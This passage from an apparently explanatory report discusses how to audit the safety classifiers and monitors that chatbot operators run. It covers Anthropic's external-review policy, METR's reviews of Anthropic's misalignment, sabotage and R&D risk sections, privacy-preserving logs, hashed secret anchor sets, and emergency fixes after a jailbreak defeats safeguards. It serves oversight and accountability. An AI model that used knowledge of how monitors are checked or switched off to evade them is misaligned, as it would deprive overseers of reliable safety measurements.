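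Two older standards come closer to the tests. ISO 10012 covers the management of measurement processes and equipment, and is used more for guidance than for certification. ISO/IEC 17025, for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to record the software version of its equipment, establish traceability, validate software changes before using them, and identify what changed when it reissues a report. An operator that adopted those four practices would pass much of the audit. But the standards were designed around laboratories and gauges, and chatbot operators generally aren't required to follow them.

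ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI logs, was still a draft in 2025, so an auditor should check its current status before citing it. OpenTelemetry's field names are only a convention that developers may adopt.

### What outside reviewers of Anthropic can see

Anthropic's policy goes further than the law on outside review, though it binds only Anthropic. It requires a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information readers need to assess the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

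The policy entitles reviewers to the report and some answers to follow-up questions, but not to logs, stored conversations or a deployment history. A reviewer could therefore meet every requirement without running any of the six tests. Each year, an outside party separately checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but not whether the results were good.

One clause comes close to requiring Anthropic to report breaks. When a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report, three to six months later. Switching off a classifier would surely be noteworthy, but Anthropic decides whether a new version with slightly different sensitivity is.

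METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows how much reviewers can check from a report alone. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and used only the internal version of the August report. They could assess Anthropic's argument and its account of its own safeguards. The public version has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models and evaluates those monitors, but nobody can use a report alone to recompute a monitor's error rate or find an unrecorded change. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions.

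METR had more information for its other reviews. Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Five days before the lightweight review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The work for the lightweight review predates that access.

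METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The assessment concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research, not whether its monitoring numbers are sound. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it responded to the redactions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Because of the redactions, readers can't weigh much of the evidence behind this disagreement.

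Evaluators who work inside a company could in principle run all six tests. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, but notes that there are no standards yet for what they may see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. An auditor paid by the operator has a reason to choose an easy week, so the contract should at least let the auditor pick the samples and publish a failed test.

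### Cost, privacy and secret anchors

The cost of an audit depends mostly on how much experts have to read. In the worked example they read 2,000 flagged conversations, which takes 100 hours at three minutes each. Comparing the change record with the deployment log might take only a day, and that comparison exposed the unrecorded classifier. A small operator could repeat it every quarter, along with the search for jumps and the access check, and pay for expert reading only when one of the three fails or a published claim depends on the answer.

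Privacy is a stronger objection, because an audit works best on old conversations and users have good reasons to want them deleted. An operator can delete the words but keep each conversation's date, score, verdict and classifier version, which is enough to recompute a published rate and find the jumps. These records still need protection if someone could link them to a person. Any overlap run has to happen before deletion. The auditor can read the remaining text on the operator's machines without taking copies. After deletion, nobody can check whether a verdict was right, so the auditor should mark that test as not done.

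Anchor sets present the opposite problem, since the operator has to keep them secret. If the operator published a set, a future judge could be trained on the answers, and attackers could see where the policy's boundary lies. But secrecy would let the operator quietly drop the items that a new classifier gets wrong. To prevent this, the operator can freeze the set and publish its hash, the short code used earlier to identify files. An auditor who later sees the items can recompute the hash and confirm that the items haven't changed. The hash can't show that the items were well chosen, so the auditor should also bring a small set that the operator has never seen.

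### When a fix cannot wait

Requiring an overlap run before every change could cause more harm than it prevents. If a newly discovered jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, produces 500 harmful answers a day, waiting two weeks for an overlap run would allow 7,000 more. The validate-first rule in ISO/IEC 17025 suits a laboratory that can hold back a result for a day, but not a classifier meant to block harmful answers in real time.

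An operator can usually fix a monitoring instrument immediately and still keep its time series comparable. Running the old and new versions on the same stored conversations gives nearly the same information after the switch as before it, provided that the old version and the text have been kept. An emergency procedure can therefore postpone this comparison, as long as it includes the few steps needed to preserve both.

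| When | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Before the switch, in minutes | Gets a second person's approval, and saves the old version, its settings and its latest anchor scores |
| At the switch | Opens a change record with the exact time and marks a provisional break on the chart |
| The same day | Sends a few seeds to check that logging and flagging still work, and sets aside a random sample of conversations from before the fix |
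| Within five working days | Scores that sample with both versions and has experts read the disagreements |
| Within ten working days | Publishes the size of the break, or states that it is unknown, and recomputes the alarm line |

If the classifier also blocks answers, the sample should come from before the fix. After the fix, many harmful conversations will stop at the block, so the old version would be scoring exchanges that never contained the harmful answer. If a provider has already withdrawn the old version, only the saved anchor scores remain for comparison, and the break may have to stay on the chart permanently.

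Switching off a monitor that produces too many false flags can also be urgent, for instance when it blocks a hospital's legitimate questions. Because this removes protection, it should require a working fallback and an expiry date as well as the second approval.

A team under pressure could call every change an emergency. The auditor can count how many changes took the emergency route and how many of those met the ten-day deadline. If 12 of a year's 20 changes were emergencies and seven of those still have no measured effect, the emergency route has become a way to avoid the overlap run. A simple remedy is to hold back all non-urgent changes to a monitor until the operator has closed that monitor's overdue records.
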